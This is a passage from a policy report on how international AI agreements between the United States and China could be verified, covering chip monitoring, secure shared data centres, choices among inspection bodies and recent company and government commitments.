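The two reports disagree partly because they are based on different assumptions about what verification must handle. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work without exposing it. They also assume that developers can train efficiently across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are committed enough to accept intrusive inspections. An inspector with a camera could help to verify a commercial data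 centre now, but an intelligence agency would probably not admit one.

Researchers also disagree about how easily devices that monitor chips from outside could be added to existing hardware. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues think the strongest network taps would require changes to the hardware around the chips, some of which is proprietary. Taps placed further away would be easier to install but would capture less traffic.

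November 2026 is two years after Scher and Thiergart's report. Funding has been scarce by the industry's standards. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for this kind of device in 2024, and expected another $2–10 million for a wider range of hardware methods in 2025. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that solutions for monitoring chips inside declared facilities were "not yet finalized".

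As of late 2026, inspectors could count chips, meter their power, question staff and, if the developer gave them its code and data, rerun samples of its work. They could also test a model confidentially on a small scale, as the UK's AI Security Institute has shown in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. But a government should not yet expect equipment to prove that a rival's large data centre did only what it declared, particularly if the rival was determined to cheat.

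### Checking without taking secrets

The code and data that would let a verifier rerun a training run are among the things a competitor would most like to steal, and the model's weights are even more sensitive. An article in War on the Rocks, a website about defence and foreign policy, argues that solving one verification problem can therefore make another worse. Its test case is a US–Chinese agreement to declare large training runs in advance. Each check may reveal something strategically valuable, but limiting what inspectors see leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand more checks.

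One proposed solution is a data centre that neither side can use alone. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The developer or its government controls the outer room, blocks communications and searches people as they leave. The computers can examine the code, data and weights, but the verifier takes out only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail".

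A short answer limits how much information anyone can steal, but also how much the verifier learns from a failure. Human auditors could investigate further if they saw intermediate results, but this would leak more information. AI auditors might eventually do the same work and then have their memories wiped, but it is unclear when they will be reliable enough. Publishing the tests makes them easier for both sides to trust but also easier to cheat, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some secret.

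A list of data centres is much less sensitive than a model. It could help an enemy choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. So governments that refuse to share code could still begin by declaring where their data centres are and how many chips they contain.

### Who would collect and judge the evidence?

A new international agency would be the most familiar arrangement. A developer might trust its inspectors more than a rival government's, because they would have less reason to steal technology. But the agency would have fewer ways to find hidden sites, because governments are unlikely to let an international body run its own spies. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

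The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives governments more of the work. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored chips. The treaty would also support separate American and Chinese verification, so neither country would have to rely entirely on the technical body's findings.

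Plan A divides the work similarly. Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies, and every country in the agreement could check what the others were doing. This avoids creating one global regulator with power over all AI development. But if the United States and China disagreed about a suspicious site, there might be nobody whose judgement both would accept.

Countries without good satellites or large intelligence services would be in a weaker position. Baker and colleagues suggest that they could rely on the United States and China each having a strong reason to catch the other cheating. That works only while the two remain rivals on the issue. If both decided to ignore a limit, these countries might be the last to find out. They could reduce this risk by sharing the cost of commercial images and insisting on access to the original images, meter readings and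 inspection records, as well as the conclusions.

Independent evaluators could start working inside companies without a treaty. They could learn about unreleased models and compare a company's public statements with its internal records. However, they would know little about companies that had not admitted them, and a foreign government might doubt their independence. Evaluators also need the right to publish critical findings without the company's approval. Otherwise, outsiders could not tell whether silence meant that the evaluators had found no problems.

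These arrangements could work together, with evaluators checking individual developers, governments searching for hidden sites, and an international body guarding the shared computers and keeping the records. Baker and colleagues propose a smaller compromise, in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to interview staff.

### The case against an "IAEA for AI"

The IAEA would be a hard model to copy even if AI had an equivalent of plutonium to count, because an AI agency would have to ask the United States and China for a kind of scrutiny they have never accepted from the IAEA.

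Another objection is that the IAEA adapted slowly, taking eight years after the discovery in Iraq to draw its first broader conclusions about states. AI hardware and training methods can change several times in that period, so an agency that had to renegotiate its powers after every change would probably be enforcing outdated rules. The IAEA also deals mainly with governments, whereas private companies hold most of the important information about AI.

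Supporters can reply that an AI agency needn't copy the IAEA's membership, powers or pace. The treaty could set broad duties and let a technical body revise the thresholds, as the MIRI draft allows. The treaty could also make governments responsible for obtaining information from their companies. The agency could start with a narrow job, such as keeping a confidential register of large data centres, before it was asked to judge whether a whole country was complying.

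That reply is convincing about slow procedures but less convincing about enforcement power. A technical body can update a number quickly, but it cannot make the United States or China open a building to inspectors. Iran's refusal to let inspectors back in shows how little an agency can verify once a government stops cooperating.

### What companies and governments have agreed so far

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. The value of these promises will depend on which records the evaluators can see, whether they can examine training as it happens, and who decides what they publish.

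Later that month, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue about the technology (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could help the two governments deal with an accident, but it would not by itself give either one a list of the other's data centres or permission to visit them.
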